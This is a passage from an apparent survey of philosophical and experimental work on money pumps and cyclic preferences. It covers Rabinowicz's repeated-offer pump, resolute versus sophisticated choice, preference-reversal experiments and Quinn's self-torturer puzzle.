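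Rabinowicz reports a worry of the philosopher Howard Sobel that applies even to benign cycles. Sobel thought that an option's appeal depends partly on what the agent expects to happen. As Mr. S. becomes more certain that he will choose C, the option he prefers to C may start to look more attractive, and C may no longer seem worth choosing by the time he decides. If this happened with every option in the cycle, he could never settle on a plan.

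### Gauthier and the toxin puzzle

David Gauthier defended a similar view of plans, starting from the problem of cooperation. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* summarises the central claim of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* as the claim that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of choosing whatever maximises one's own utility. David Hume's example of two farmers shows why somebody might want this disposition. The farmer whose corn ripens first will get help only if the neighbour expects help in return. But once the first harvest is in, that farmer gains nothing by helping the neighbour. If the neighbour knows that the farmer always does whatever is best at the time, the farmer will have to harvest alone.

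Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, drops the other person's harvest and makes the reward depend only on an intention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description, a billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire offers you a million dollars for having, when midnight comes, the intention of drinking it the next afternoon. The money would arrive in the morning, hours before you were due to drink. You don't have to drink it to get the money, but you may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

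Most people would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking will only make you ill for a day. If you can see tonight that you will have no reason to drink, you will expect not to, and then it is hard to see how you could intend to.

Gauthier and McClennen both concluded that it is rational to drink. On their view, to be rational is to follow the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, and this need not be the one that picks the best act on each occasion. People who always pick the best act can't form the intention, and so they go without the million. People who keep to plans they did well to adopt can form it, and get the money. Having adopted such a plan, they are not merely permitted to drink the toxin but rationally required to. (Michael Bratman's defence of plans relies instead on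 whether the agent will later regret abandoning them.)

The objection is that drinking is pointless once the money is in the bank. The billionaire won't take it back, and having planned to drink doesn't make the illness any less unpleasant. According to the encyclopedia, there is no general agreement that drinking is rational, and some people find the idea completely counterintuitive.

An example from Derek Parfit, also described in the entry, shows where the argument may go wrong. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to stay. It was rational to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. Similarly, it might be rational to become the kind of person who drinks the toxin but irrational to drink it. Gauthier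 and McClennen therefore need some reason why, if it is rational to adopt a plan, it is also rational to carry it out. Rabinowicz later made the related objection that resolve is good to have but not required by rationality.

The objection has less force against Mr. S. than against the toxin drinker. When Mr. S. refuses the third offer, he saves $20 and ends up with B less $40, one of the results he found acceptable when he considered all four, whereas the toxin drinker gets nothing for being ill. Still, Mr. S. would rather have A less $60 than B less $40, and a defender of separability will say that he too is giving up something he wants for the sake of a plan.

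### How a plan could bind

McClennen therefore had to explain how resolute choosers bring themselves to do what they would otherwise prefer not to do. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen's answer in 1990 was that commitment to a plan changes the agent's evaluations. At the start, Mr. S. prefers A less $60 to B less $40. If he adopts the plan for B, then by the time he has made two trades he prefers B less $40. He can refuse the third offer without a struggle because he no longer wants to accept it.

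This explains why Mr. S. sticks to his plan, but it weakens the defence of cyclic preferences. If he prefers B less $40 at node 3, he isn't choosing against his preference there. He escapes the money pump because one of the preferences in his cycle has reversed, at least for as long as the plan lasts. The defence was meant to show that he could keep all his preferences and change only how he chooses.

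By 1997 McClennen was also arguing that both the earlier and the later self have reason to value planning. According to Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, his argument is that coordinating one's choices over time saves scarce resources, which the agent values both when planning and when acting. The saver's later self also loses the $5 that she pays for a locked account, so both selves would gain if she could trust herself to wait. This gives the later self a general reason to be someone who keeps to plans, but it doesn't explain how she turns down the $100 when it is in front of her and she would rather have it than wait.

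McClennen now suggested that the explanation might vary from case to case. Sometimes, as he had said in 1990, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences. Sometimes it makes departing from the plan unfeasible. And sometimes the agent's ordinary preferences stay the same, but it acts on a second-order preference for being steadfast. Only the last case leaves Mr. S. with both his original cycle at node 3 and the freedom to act on it. McClennen expected the best account to combine all three ideas, but he admitted that "I have not yet worked out an account that I find fully satisfactory."

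## 2000 and 2001: a money pump that works against foresight

A sophisticated Mr. S. escapes the standard pump because a single refusal ends it. In the autumn of 1997, while thinking about an early draft of a paper by Howard Sobel, Rabinowicz realised that a dean who repeats a refused offer can get Mr. S. to make every trade, even though Mr. S. sees from the start where the trades lead. Rabinowicz published this pump in 2000.

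### Three visits from a persistent dean

Mr. S. holds A, and the dean announces that he will visit three times. On each visit, the dean offers him the next post in the sequence C, B, A for $20. If Mr. S. refuses, the dean repeats the offer on the next visit. His final post and the total he pays therefore depend only on how many offers he accepts.

| Offers accepted | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A |
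| One | C less $20 |
| Two | B less $40 |
| Three | A less $60 |

He prefers each result to the one above it, and the first to the last.

At the third visit, the dean will offer Mr. S. something he prefers to whatever he then holds, and no more offers will follow, so he would accept.

Suppose he accepted on the first visit, so that he holds C on the second. If he accepts again, he will also accept on the third visit and end with A less $60. If he refuses, he will be offered B again on the third visit and end with B less $40. He prefers A less $60, so he accepts. If he still holds A on the second visit, accepting leads to B less $40 and refusing to C less $20. He prefers B less $40, so he accepts in that case too.

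So on the first visit, accepting leads to A less $60 and refusing leads to B less $40. He accepts, and by the end of the third visit he has paid $60 for the post he already had.

In the standard pump, he stopped because he compared A less $60 with C less $20. He never faces that comparison here, because each refusal reduces the total number of trades by only one. He is always comparing neighbouring rows of the table, and he always prefers the lower one. He also never chooses between A less $60 and A, because keeping A would take three refusals and he can't make them all in a single choice.

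Even with two visits, he would accept both offers and end with B less $40, although he started with A and prefers it. In the standard pump, he would have kept A if the dean had announced only two offers.

Rabinowicz proved that the result holds for cycles of any length and any number of visits. Suppose Mr. S. has made k trades, m visits will follow this one, and he will accept on all of them whatever he does now. He will make k + m trades if he refuses and k + m + 1 if he accepts. Accepting therefore gets him the next option in the cycle for one more payment, and he prefers that to the result of refusing. On the last visit, m is zero and he has no later choices to predict, so he accepts. He therefore also accepts on the visit before it, and so on back to the first.

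The proof assumes that one more payment never reverses a preference, however many payments he has already made. This is plausible for three trades but less so for a pump long enough to ruin him, because he would have to keep paying $20 for a change of title when he had almost nothing left. The proof also assumes that he would still expect to be rational in future choices after refusing an offer that backward induction requires him to accept. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later found a way to weaken this second assumption.

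Like the standard pump, this one works whether the cycle is benign or vicious.

In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) described another problem in which backward induction is self-defeating. Suppose Mr. S. has A, and the dean offers him three free swaps in turn: A for B, B for C, and C for A plus $20. The offers stop if he refuses one. Mr. S. would refuse the last offer because he prefers C to A even with the bonus. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would keep B. The first is then a choice between A and B, and he keeps A. He forgoes $20 that he could have gained by accepting all three offers, but nobody has exploited him, since forgoing a benefit is different from paying for something one already has.

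### What resolve can do

A resolute Mr. S. with a benign cycle can again plan for any result except A minus $60, so the dean can't get him to pay for A.

Keeping A is harder than in the standard pump because he has to refuse three times instead of once. On the last visit he must turn down C less $20, which he prefers to A, even though no further offers could follow.

The plan for B less $40 can be easier to carry out. If he refuses on the first visit, he can accept on the other two, as he would want to anyway, so his only difficult refusal comes at the start. If he accepts the first two offers instead, he has to refuse the third after his plan has had time to weaken.

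Rabinowicz points out that resolute choice also faces a problem when several routes lead to the same result. Suppose Mr. S. plans to accept twice and then refuse. After the first trade, he could put off the second until the last visit and still end with B less $40. If he cares only about results, he has no reason to prefer his original plan to this variation. To follow the original plan exactly, he must also care about reaching the result the way he planned.

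Rabinowicz denies that being able to adopt a plan gives an agent an extra option at the first node and so changes the decision problem. His reason is that "a resolute agent is not a robot". The dean still visits three times, and Mr. S. can abandon his plan on any visit.

But if his cycle is vicious, he still has no plan to adopt, which Rabinowicz calls a genuine quandary. A sophisticated Mr. S. with the same vicious cycle would know what to do at every visit, but he would pay the $60.

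### Sobel's George

Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, considered how both pumps would affect George, an agent whose cyclic preferences Sobel thought could be reasonable. Backward induction protects George from the standard pump but ruins him in the pump with repeated offers. Sobel thought that letting George choose whole courses of action, rather than one act at a time, might not help. George would be safe if he were capable of resolute choice, but Sobel considered his inability a misfortune, not a fault.

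Rabinowicz traces Sobel's worry that even an agent with a benign cycle might never settle on a plan to a distinction between two kinds of preference. The first kind ranks all the options from most to least welcome given the agent's current beliefs, so it can't be cyclic. The second compares two options on the supposition that one of them will come about. These pairwise preferences can form a cycle because each supposition may change what the agent expects. For example, if Mr. S. supposed that his only choices were full and assistant professor, he might infer that the department promotes people quickly and therefore find the assistant post more attractive.

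On this account every cycle is benign, because once Mr. S. supposes that he will get one of the three posts, he can rank them by how welcome each would be. But becoming sure of one post can also change his expectations, and therefore his ranking, so the post he is about to choose may no longer come first.

This can happen only if the appeal of an option depends on what the agent expects. Coffee with one lump of sugar tastes the same however sure the drinker is of choosing it, so Sobel's worry gives the drinker little reason to keep reconsidering.

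### An agent that distrusts its later beliefs

Rabinowicz had now argued that agents with cyclic preferences can be exploited, but he still didn't think this made their preferences irrational. One can judge an attitude by its consequences or by the reasons for it. Someone may have good reasons for each preference in a cycle, and losing money because of the cycle doesn't make those reasons any worse. Inferring irrationality from the loss alone requires assuming that only consequences can justify an attitude, a view Rabinowicz considers too extreme.

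He compares cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, a principle about belief. According to Reflection, if you suppose that you will later think a claim 50% likely, you should now think it 50% likely on that supposition. The usual objection is that you may have good reason to distrust your later beliefs. Suppose a man thinks there is a one-in-five chance that propaganda will reduce his confidence in some claim to 50%, and that the claim will still be 75% likely to be true if this happens.

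A bookmaker offers him two bets. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if his confidence falls to 50%. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, but the bookmaker will refund the $15 if his confidence doesn't fall. Both bets are fair by his present beliefs. If his confidence does fall, the bookmaker will offer to buy back the second bet for $10, a price that will then seem fair to him.

The man loses $1 overall whether or not his confidence falls. If it doesn't fall, he loses $1 on the first bet and gets back what he paid for the second. If it does, he makes $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second.

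He can foresee all this, but refusing the first two bets won't help him if the bookmaker is persistent. If his confidence falls, the bookmaker will still offer him $10 for a promise to pay $20 if the claim is true, and he will agree. By his present beliefs, that deal would cost him $5 on average, and there is a one-in-five chance that he will make it. He therefore expects to lose $1 even if he refuses the first two bets, so a small bonus for each bet will make him take them all. Brian Skyrms had made this point about a persistent bookmaker in 1993, remarking that "Seeing it coming does not help." Rabinowicz came across it only after finishing his own paper.

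The man's loss doesn't show that he ought to trust beliefs he expects to get from propaganda. Rabinowicz argues that if it can be rational to violate Reflection despite the loss, it may also be rational to have cyclic preferences.

He acknowledges an important difference, which he credits Magnus Jiborn and McClennen with pressing. The man expects his judgement to get worse, but Mr. S. expects to have the same preferences on the dean's last visit as on the first, so he can't blame his loss on a later self with worse judgement.

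### A husband and wife

Rabinowicz answers that rationality in action is local. The person who decides on the third visit is Mr. S. as he is then, and whether his decision is rational depends on what he believes and values at that time. How well his decisions fit together over time is a separate question.

His analogy is a married couple who own things in common but make decisions independently. Suppose they own a cottage, A, and a dealer has two others, B and C. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. The wife pays a small fee to swap A for C, the husband pays to swap C for B, and the wife pays to swap B for A. They end up with their original cottage after paying three fees, although neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks it would be better for the couple to coordinate, but denies that either is irrational if they don't.

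A couple who reasoned back from the last offer would escape this series if a refusal ended the offers. But the dealer could still exploit them by asking the wife for a small fee to go away, and telling her that if she refuses, he will offer her husband B for the cottage. If the husband would accept, the wife will pay, because she would rather lose the fee than end up with B. They both know what is happening, and they would have kept A for free if the husband could have promised to turn the dealer down.

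Gustafsson objects to a similar defence by Brian Hedden, who compares the agent's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Those players do worse than they could have done together, but only because their preferences differ. Mr. S.'s successive selves have the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones chose, so one would expect them to coordinate. The same objection applies to the analogy with the couple.

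However, it isn't clear that having the same preferences on every visit helps Mr. S. He always prefers A to A less $60, but he also always prefers A less $60 to B less $40. When he accepts the last offer, he acts on a preference that all his earlier selves share.

Gustafsson can reply that this is what is wrong with the preferences. Discussing a later pump, he argues that the agent's first choice may well be rational given its preferences, and that the argument is aimed at their cyclic structure, which prevents the agent from securing what it could have kept for free. Rabinowicz could agree that the cycle causes the loss. But the couple's different tastes also cause their loss, and nobody thinks that either spouse's tastes must therefore be irrational.

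### Wise choice

According to Rabinowicz, resolve is an ability that people have to different degrees. It tends to be stronger over short periods, people can improve it with practice, and it may be partly genetic. It is usually good to have, but he does not think rationality requires it. Whether you can control your later choices is one of the facts to consider in deciding what to do now, so which decision is rational may depend on it.

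In 1995 he had proposed wise choice, a compromise between sophisticated and resolute choice. A wise chooser considers all possible plans, but treats a plan as feasible only if they expect to carry it out once they adopt it. They then pick a choiceworthy result from those the feasible plans lead to. A resolute person has more feasible plans, but wise choice does not require anyone to be resolute.

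When the dean makes repeated offers, a wise Mr. S. might trust himself to refuse both of the later offers, only one of them, or neither. The uncovered-choice rule then gives these verdicts:

| Later offers he could refuse against his preference | Feasible results | Results the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | B less $40, A less $60 | A less $60 |
| One | C less $20, B less $40, A less $60 | Any of these |
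| Both | All four | A, C less $20, B less $40 |

With no resolve, he acts like a sophisticated chooser and pays the $60. With a little resolve, he may avoid paying, but the rule still permits him to choose A less $60. Only A could rule out that result, and he doesn't expect to carry out the plan for A. The rule forbids him to pay for what he already has only if he can trust himself to refuse every offer, even if he then chooses a plan that requires fewer refusals.

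A sophisticated chooser also expects to choose rationally later, while a wise chooser may predict that they will choose badly and plan around it.

Rabinowicz is stricter about decisions made at the same time. If somebody accepted all at once a set of bets that guaranteed a loss, he would take this as proof that something was deeply wrong with them. But anyone with a little logical insight would add up the bets and refuse the set, so this kind of exploitation, which would prove irrationality, isn't a serious possibility. Exploitation over time is a serious possibility, but in his view it doesn't prove irrationality. He concludes that good pragmatic arguments for constraints on preferences will be hard to find.

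In 2002 the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that the pump with repeated offers doesn't show Mr. S. to be irrational, because he never chooses an option worse than another he could have chosen at that moment. On the first visit, he can refuse one offer but can't settle what he will do about the others. Levi therefore regarded the $60 as a tax on cyclic preferences.

Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, accepts this description of the example but shows that a small change avoids the objection. Suppose Mr. S. can settle all three visits in advance but considers each offer separately when the dean makes it. He still loses the $60, although he could have decided at the start to refuse every offer. Rabinowicz concludes that such pumps give people a reason to avoid cyclic preferences if they want to be free to make decisions one at a time. He also thinks transitivity has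 a strong claim to be a requirement of rationality, but needs some other defence.

### Safety without consistency

In 2001 the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden asked whether money pump arguments justify the standard assumptions about consistent behaviour. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps. Anyone who refuses every trade is invulnerable, so they also required what they called maximal opportunism. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

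According to Gustafsson, they also suggested an idea similar to a rule that the philosopher Arif Ahmed later defended. Roughly, an agent following the rule avoids, if it can, any step that might permissibly lead to a result it would have ruled out in a choice among all its plans. Mr. S. would therefore refuse on the dean's first visit, because accepting could lead to A less $60. He could then accept both later offers and still avoid the pump, ending with B less $40.

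Cubitt and Sugden also found two further conditions which, together with maximal opportunism, imply that the agent's choices fit a single ordering of the options and satisfy the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, a choice between two gambles should not depend on what happens in cases where both give the same result. Avoiding money pumps and being maximally opportunist therefore do not by themselves require an agent to have a single ordering, and anyone who wants to derive one in this way also has to defend the further conditions.

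## 1985 to 2018: how people choose in experiments

Since 1985, economists have also tried money pumps on real people. Most of their subjects showed preference reversal, which means choosing one bet over another but putting a higher price on the bet they turned down. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported the pattern in 1971. When they let people play for real payoffs, 32% of the responses were reversals in which people chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, and only 5% were reversals in the opposite direction, according to *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003).

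Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who had given such answers. The safe bet gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one of losing 100. The long shot gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 of losing 150. He chose the safe bet on all three occasions, yet he most recently priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. At face value, these answers form a cycle in which he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to 500 points, and 500 points to the safe bet.

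Lichtenstein talked a participant through a money pump. He agreed to pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for 401 points, which left him 149 points down. He saw the problem at once but disliked both ways of fixing it. He could cut his price for the long shot to 399 points, but he said he would do that "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't really part with it for so little. Or he could choose the long shot over the safe bet, but he said he would still be happier playing the safe bet. So he might have changed an answer to stop losing points without changing his preferences.

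### Two pumps with real losses

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran money pumps on people in 1985, using real money. By Braga's account, each subject chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and later repeated the procedure. In some groups, the experimenters ran the pump once on every pair in which the subject had priced the rejected bet above the chosen one. Somebody who chose the safe bet, but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, had to buy the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for $3. This cost the subject $2 of an initial $7 stake.

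| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average gap between the two prices, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The gap between the prices was also the amount a pumped subject lost on each reversal. In the second run, the pumped group made about a third fewer reversals, while the other group made only about a tenth fewer. Braga calls this the main, if unsurprising, result. But the pumped group started with more reversals than the other group and finished with about the same number, so chance may explain part of the drop.

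The pumped subjects did not know in the first run which trades they would be offered. The experimenters had said only that they might make any trade that fitted the subjects' answers. The subjects' first losses are therefore open to Schick's objection that the victim merely knew less than the exploiter.

In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reduced the experiment to the money pump. Their 83 subjects saw three pairs of bets, one pair at a time, and stated which bet they preferred and a fair price for each. They knew they would have to accept any trade consistent with their answers. If the answers conflicted, the experimenters pumped the subject once and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers agreed.

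On the first pair, 29 subjects reversed, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losing trades. Five of them reversed on the second pair, and none on the third. Of the 54 who were consistent on the first pair, 11 reversed on the second. By the third pair, the experimenters had pumped 40 people at least once. One of those 40 reversed on the third pair, compared with six of the 43 who had never lost anything.

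### Did their preferences change?

The subjects could not refuse a trade in either experiment. Mr. S. can turn down one of the dean's offers and keep all his preferences, but these subjects could stop their losses only by changing a choice or a price. The experiments therefore can't show how many people would have seen the trades coming and refused one. They also can't show whether somebody who changed an answer had also changed their mind.

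Chu and Chu's subjects had especially little reason to report their true preferences because, as Braga points out, they had no chance of playing the bets. The subjects could protect themselves by naming a slightly higher price for whichever bet they had just chosen, whatever they thought it was worth.

It is also doubtful that most of these people had cyclic preferences. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman examined 620 reversals in which a fixed sum of money lay between the two prices. They had also asked the subjects to choose between that sum and each bet. The student, for example, would choose between 500 points and the long shot, and then between 500 points and the safe bet. Someone with cyclic preferences would take the long shot over the money and the money over the safe bet.

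Only 10% of the cases followed that pattern. In 65.5%, people chose the sum of money over either bet, even though they had priced the long shot above that sum. Their choices were transitive, but the price was inconsistent with them. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested that people overprice long shots because, when they have to name a sum, they start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds.

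Later pumping experiments fit this explanation. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe a 2003 study by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren. Its subjects applied what they had learned from being pumped to hypothetical bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly by lowering their prices for long shots. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got the same effects by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anybody's money. Their subjects also gave lower prices for unlikely prizes that were not part of any pair. If people overprice long shots, the subjects may have been correcting that mistake, or they may have become warier of long shots in general, and they could have done either without giving up a cyclic preference.

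Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about everyday markets from such experiments. People seldom meet an open money pump outside a confidence trick, and they probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep. Such a rule would suit a defender of cyclic preferences, since it changes how people respond to offers but not their preferences. In an experiment by Loomes and colleagues, people traded in repeated markets without a money pump, and preference reversal did not decline.

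### Fifty students and twelve trees

To find out how people choose when they are free to refuse, experimenters need to give them a decision tree. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 50 students at the University of York three sets of four trees. These are the trees in one set:

| Tree | What the subject chooses between |
|---|---|
| 1 | A 25% chance of £30, or a 20% chance of £50 |
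| 2 | £30 for certain, or an 80% chance of £50, but with only a 25% chance of getting to choose |
| 3 | A gamble with a 25% chance of £31 and otherwise £1, or going on to tree 2 |
| 4 | A single choice among the two gambles in tree 1 and the £31 gamble in tree 3 |

Tree 3 has the same structure as McClennen's ticket example and separates the types in the same way. A subject might prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but like a 20% chance of £50 best of the three gambles in tree 4. In tree 3, she goes on and takes the £30 if she is naive, goes on and takes the 80% chance of £50 if resolute, and takes the £31 gamble at the start if sophisticated.

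Hey and Lotito asked subjects for bids instead of asking what they planned to do, for three reasons. Subjects would have had no incentive to answer honestly, the question might have prompted them to make a plan, and holding them to their answers would have turned the plan into a commitment. Subjects in groups of five bid for each tree and then played all twelve. The experimenters picked one tree at random and sold it to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, which gave subjects good reason to bid what each tree was worth to them.

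Naive and resolute subjects both value tree 3 as a 20% chance of £50, because they expect to go on and gamble. A sophisticated subject bids only what the £31 gamble is worth to her. Experimenters can therefore identify sophisticated subjects by their bids, then tell naive subjects from resolute ones by their choice at the second node.

Hey and Lotito note that people who face the same question twice in such experiments answer differently 25% to 35% of the time. They therefore fitted a model of each type to all 24 of a subject's bids and choices, and assigned the subject to the type that fitted best. They classified 25 subjects as naive, 20 as resolute and five as sophisticated.

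The classification means little for people who follow expected utility theory, which values a gamble by the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. Their plans do not conflict with their later preferences, so all three types would choose alike. Of the 28 subjects who clearly departed from the theory, 15 were naive, 12 were resolute and one was sophisticated.

Hey and Lotito had expected people to find it hard to be resolute. They suggested that subjects had worked out a strategy during the 15 minutes allowed for bidding and practice on each set. The low stakes may also have made it easier for subjects to act against their preferences. Everyone received £20, but only one person in five bought a tree, and only one tree in twelve was for sale, so on average a decision had one chance in sixty of affecting anybody's pay.

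### Dividing €40

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task and added the myopic type. Their 71 subjects, mostly students in Rome, worked through 27 problems. In each, the subject divided €40 between Left and Right, knowing the odds of each. The computer picked a side at random, and the subject kept only the money on that side. The subject then divided that money in the same way, and the computer picked again. At the end, the experimenters paid each subject for one randomly chosen problem.

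Hey and Panaccione calculated what each type of chooser would do if all had the same attitude to risk. In one problem, Left has a 60% chance of coming up the first time and, if it does, an 80% chance the second time.

| Chooser | Puts on Left the first time | Puts on Left the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 |

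At the second stage, the first three choosers each put 69% of their remaining money on Left, because they treat the division as a new problem. The resolute chooser puts 81% on Left, as planned at the start.

Far more of these subjects came out as resolute or sophisticated than in York:

| Subjects | Number | Naive or myopic | Resolute | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, all | 50 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
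| Hey and Lotito, clear departures from expected utility | 28 | 54% | 43% | 4% |
| Hey and Panaccione, all | 71 | 23% | 55% | 23% |
| Hey and Panaccione, clear departures from expected utility | 35 | 11% | 69% | 20% |

The shares are somewhat uncertain. When Hey and Panaccione required the best type to fit significantly better than the others, they could classify only 36 of the 71 subjects, and 61% of those 36 were resolute. In simulations with subjects of known type, their method misclassified myopic subjects as resolute 12% of the time. In the published version, *Dynamic decision making* (2011), Hey and Panaccione still classified most subjects as resolute, with fewer sophisticated subjects and even fewer of the other two types.

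The two experiments found different rates of naive choice, and their tasks differ too much to say why. But in both, resolute subjects clearly outnumbered sophisticated ones, although economists usually assume sophisticated choice when they model people whose later preferences conflict with their plans.

Caferra, Hey and colleagues have since repeated the Rome experiment with unknown odds, which subjects had to judge from a box of moving coloured squares. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, they found that a significant proportion of subjects were resolute, were sophisticated or followed expected utility. Myopic choice was slightly more common in a group that was not paid for its decisions. When the odds are unknown, people may also depart from their plans because of how they revise their beliefs. Georgalos (2016), in *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, tested whether subjects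 update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and rejected that hypothesis for more than half of them.

### Looking resolute

People can look consistent without having made a plan. A subject in Rome might have divided each sum in proportion to the odds, putting 60% on Left the first time and 80% the second, without ever looking ahead. A planner with a logarithmic utility function would make exactly the same choices, and Hey and Panaccione acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two with their data. A subject in York might have repeated at the second node what they had got used to doing in practice, without reconsidering which option they preferred.

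Neither experiment directly observed what subjects who kept to a plan would have done without one; the experimenters inferred it from the subjects' other answers. McClennen suggested in 1990 that adopting a plan can change a person's preference. The experiments could not distinguish a subject whose preference had changed in this way from one who kept to the plan against an unchanged preference.

These results are also hard to apply to Mr. S. because both experiments concern people who violate independence. The model that the experimenters fitted assigns a number to every gamble, so it assumes that preferences are transitive. Lotito's review also concentrates on independence. A York student who gambles as planned gets the result she ranked first at the start, which gives her a reason to keep to the plan. Mr. S. has no first choice, so he may find it harder to be resolute than the students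 did.

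## 2012 to 2025: the self-torturer and where to stop

Mr. S. has only four possible results, none of them terrible. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn described a cycle with far more members and far more at stake. He imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the man can try out any settings, but the dial then goes back to where it was, and he must either leave it there or move it up by one. Each step up earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently turn the dial back down.

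The self-torturer can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one up. But he can tell distant settings apart, and at setting 1,000 he would gladly return all $10 million to get back to 0. His preferences therefore form a cycle. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that the pain need not be very intense at any one moment, because it will last for the rest of his life.

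Nobody takes the man's money, so this is not a money pump. But a myopic self-torturer fares worse than a myopic Mr. S. He compares each setting only with the next, so he accepts every step and reaches 1,000 after a little over 19 years. Quinn thought most of us resemble him. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), a reprint of the paper, gives the example of people who like to eat but also care how they look.

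### Is every step worth taking?

One way out is to deny that the self-torturer should always prefer the next setting. In 1997 Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested that he describe the pain at each setting many times, in varying order. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one up 96%. They argued that he should treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even if he can't feel the difference directly. At some point the extra pain would no longer be worth the extra money, and the cycle would disappear.

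In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Tenenbaum and Raffman replied that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe the pain on other occasions. They also gave an example without any hidden differences. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of causing cancer. A smoker may think each one worth the risk, but a lifetime of smoking not worth it. Every cigarette offers the same trade, so the trade never becomes a bad one. If the smoker had to judge each cigarette separately, with stable preferences, the only consistent policies would be to smoke them all or none, yet it seems sensible to smoke a few and then quit.

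Quinn had hoped for steps so small that even an indirect comparison could not reveal them. Tenenbaum and Raffman showed that not every step can be like this. If every step were, the self-torturer couldn't tell setting 1 from setting 2, and comparing 0 and 1 with 2 wouldn't reveal a difference between them, so he couldn't tell 0 from 2 either. The same reasoning applies to each later setting up to 1,000, which he plainly can tell from 0. But like the coffee drinker, he can admit that a hidden difference exists and still not care about it.

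The best reason for leaving the self-torturer's preferences alone is that each step seems reasonable in isolation. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagined Barry, who has a bad back and is offered $100,000 to take one dose of a drug that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Barry can surely accept, however bad his back already is. They concluded that an adequate solution must let the self-torturer accept any one step offered on its own, but require him to stop somewhere when he faces the whole series.

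### Reasoning back from the top of the dial

A sophisticated self-torturer can foresee the whole series, but this helps him less than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that a rise of up to 10 settings is always worth the money to him and a larger rise never is. He then prefers setting 10 to setting 0, but prefers setting 0 to setting 11. Suppose also that refusing a step ends the offers, as in Tenenbaum and Raffman's version of the puzzle.

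At 999 he would take the last step. At 998, moving up would therefore lead to 1,000, a rise of two, so he would move up too. The same holds for every setting down to 990. But at 989, moving up would mean a rise of 11, so he would refuse. From any setting between 979 and 988, he would therefore move up to 989 and stop. At 978 he would refuse again, because 989 is 11 settings away. His stopping points continue downwards at intervals of 11 settings, and the lowest is 10. At 0 he predicts that taking the first step will lead to 10. He thinks that rise is worth the money, so he starts, and he stops at 10 with $100,000.

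This result sounds sensible only by luck. If the largest rise worth the money were 9, his stopping points would be 10 settings apart and would include 0, so he would refuse the first step. Yet he would prefer any setting from 1 to 9 to staying at 0. In general, he ends at the remainder from dividing the top setting by one more than the largest rise worth the money.

| Largest rise worth the money | Final setting if the dial goes to 1,000 | Final setting if the dial goes to 1,001 |
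|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 4 | 5 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 91 | 92 |

Someone who would accept a rise of 99 settings for $990,000 therefore gets nothing, while someone with a limit of 10 gets $100,000. If the manufacturer adds one more setting at the top of the dial, which neither of them would ever want to reach, the second person loses the $100,000.

In Quinn's version, staying put one week doesn't prevent the man from moving up the next. Suppose he will get exactly 1,000 weekly offers, whatever he does. He always prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings, so Rabinowicz's proof for repeated offers implies that he accepts every time and ends at setting 1,000.

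So with the same preferences, the man stops at 10 if a refusal ends the offers and goes to 1,000 if it doesn't. Each result depends on what he would do at a later node, where he would ignore all the settings he had already passed, and not on how much pain the money is worth overall.

### Planning where to stop

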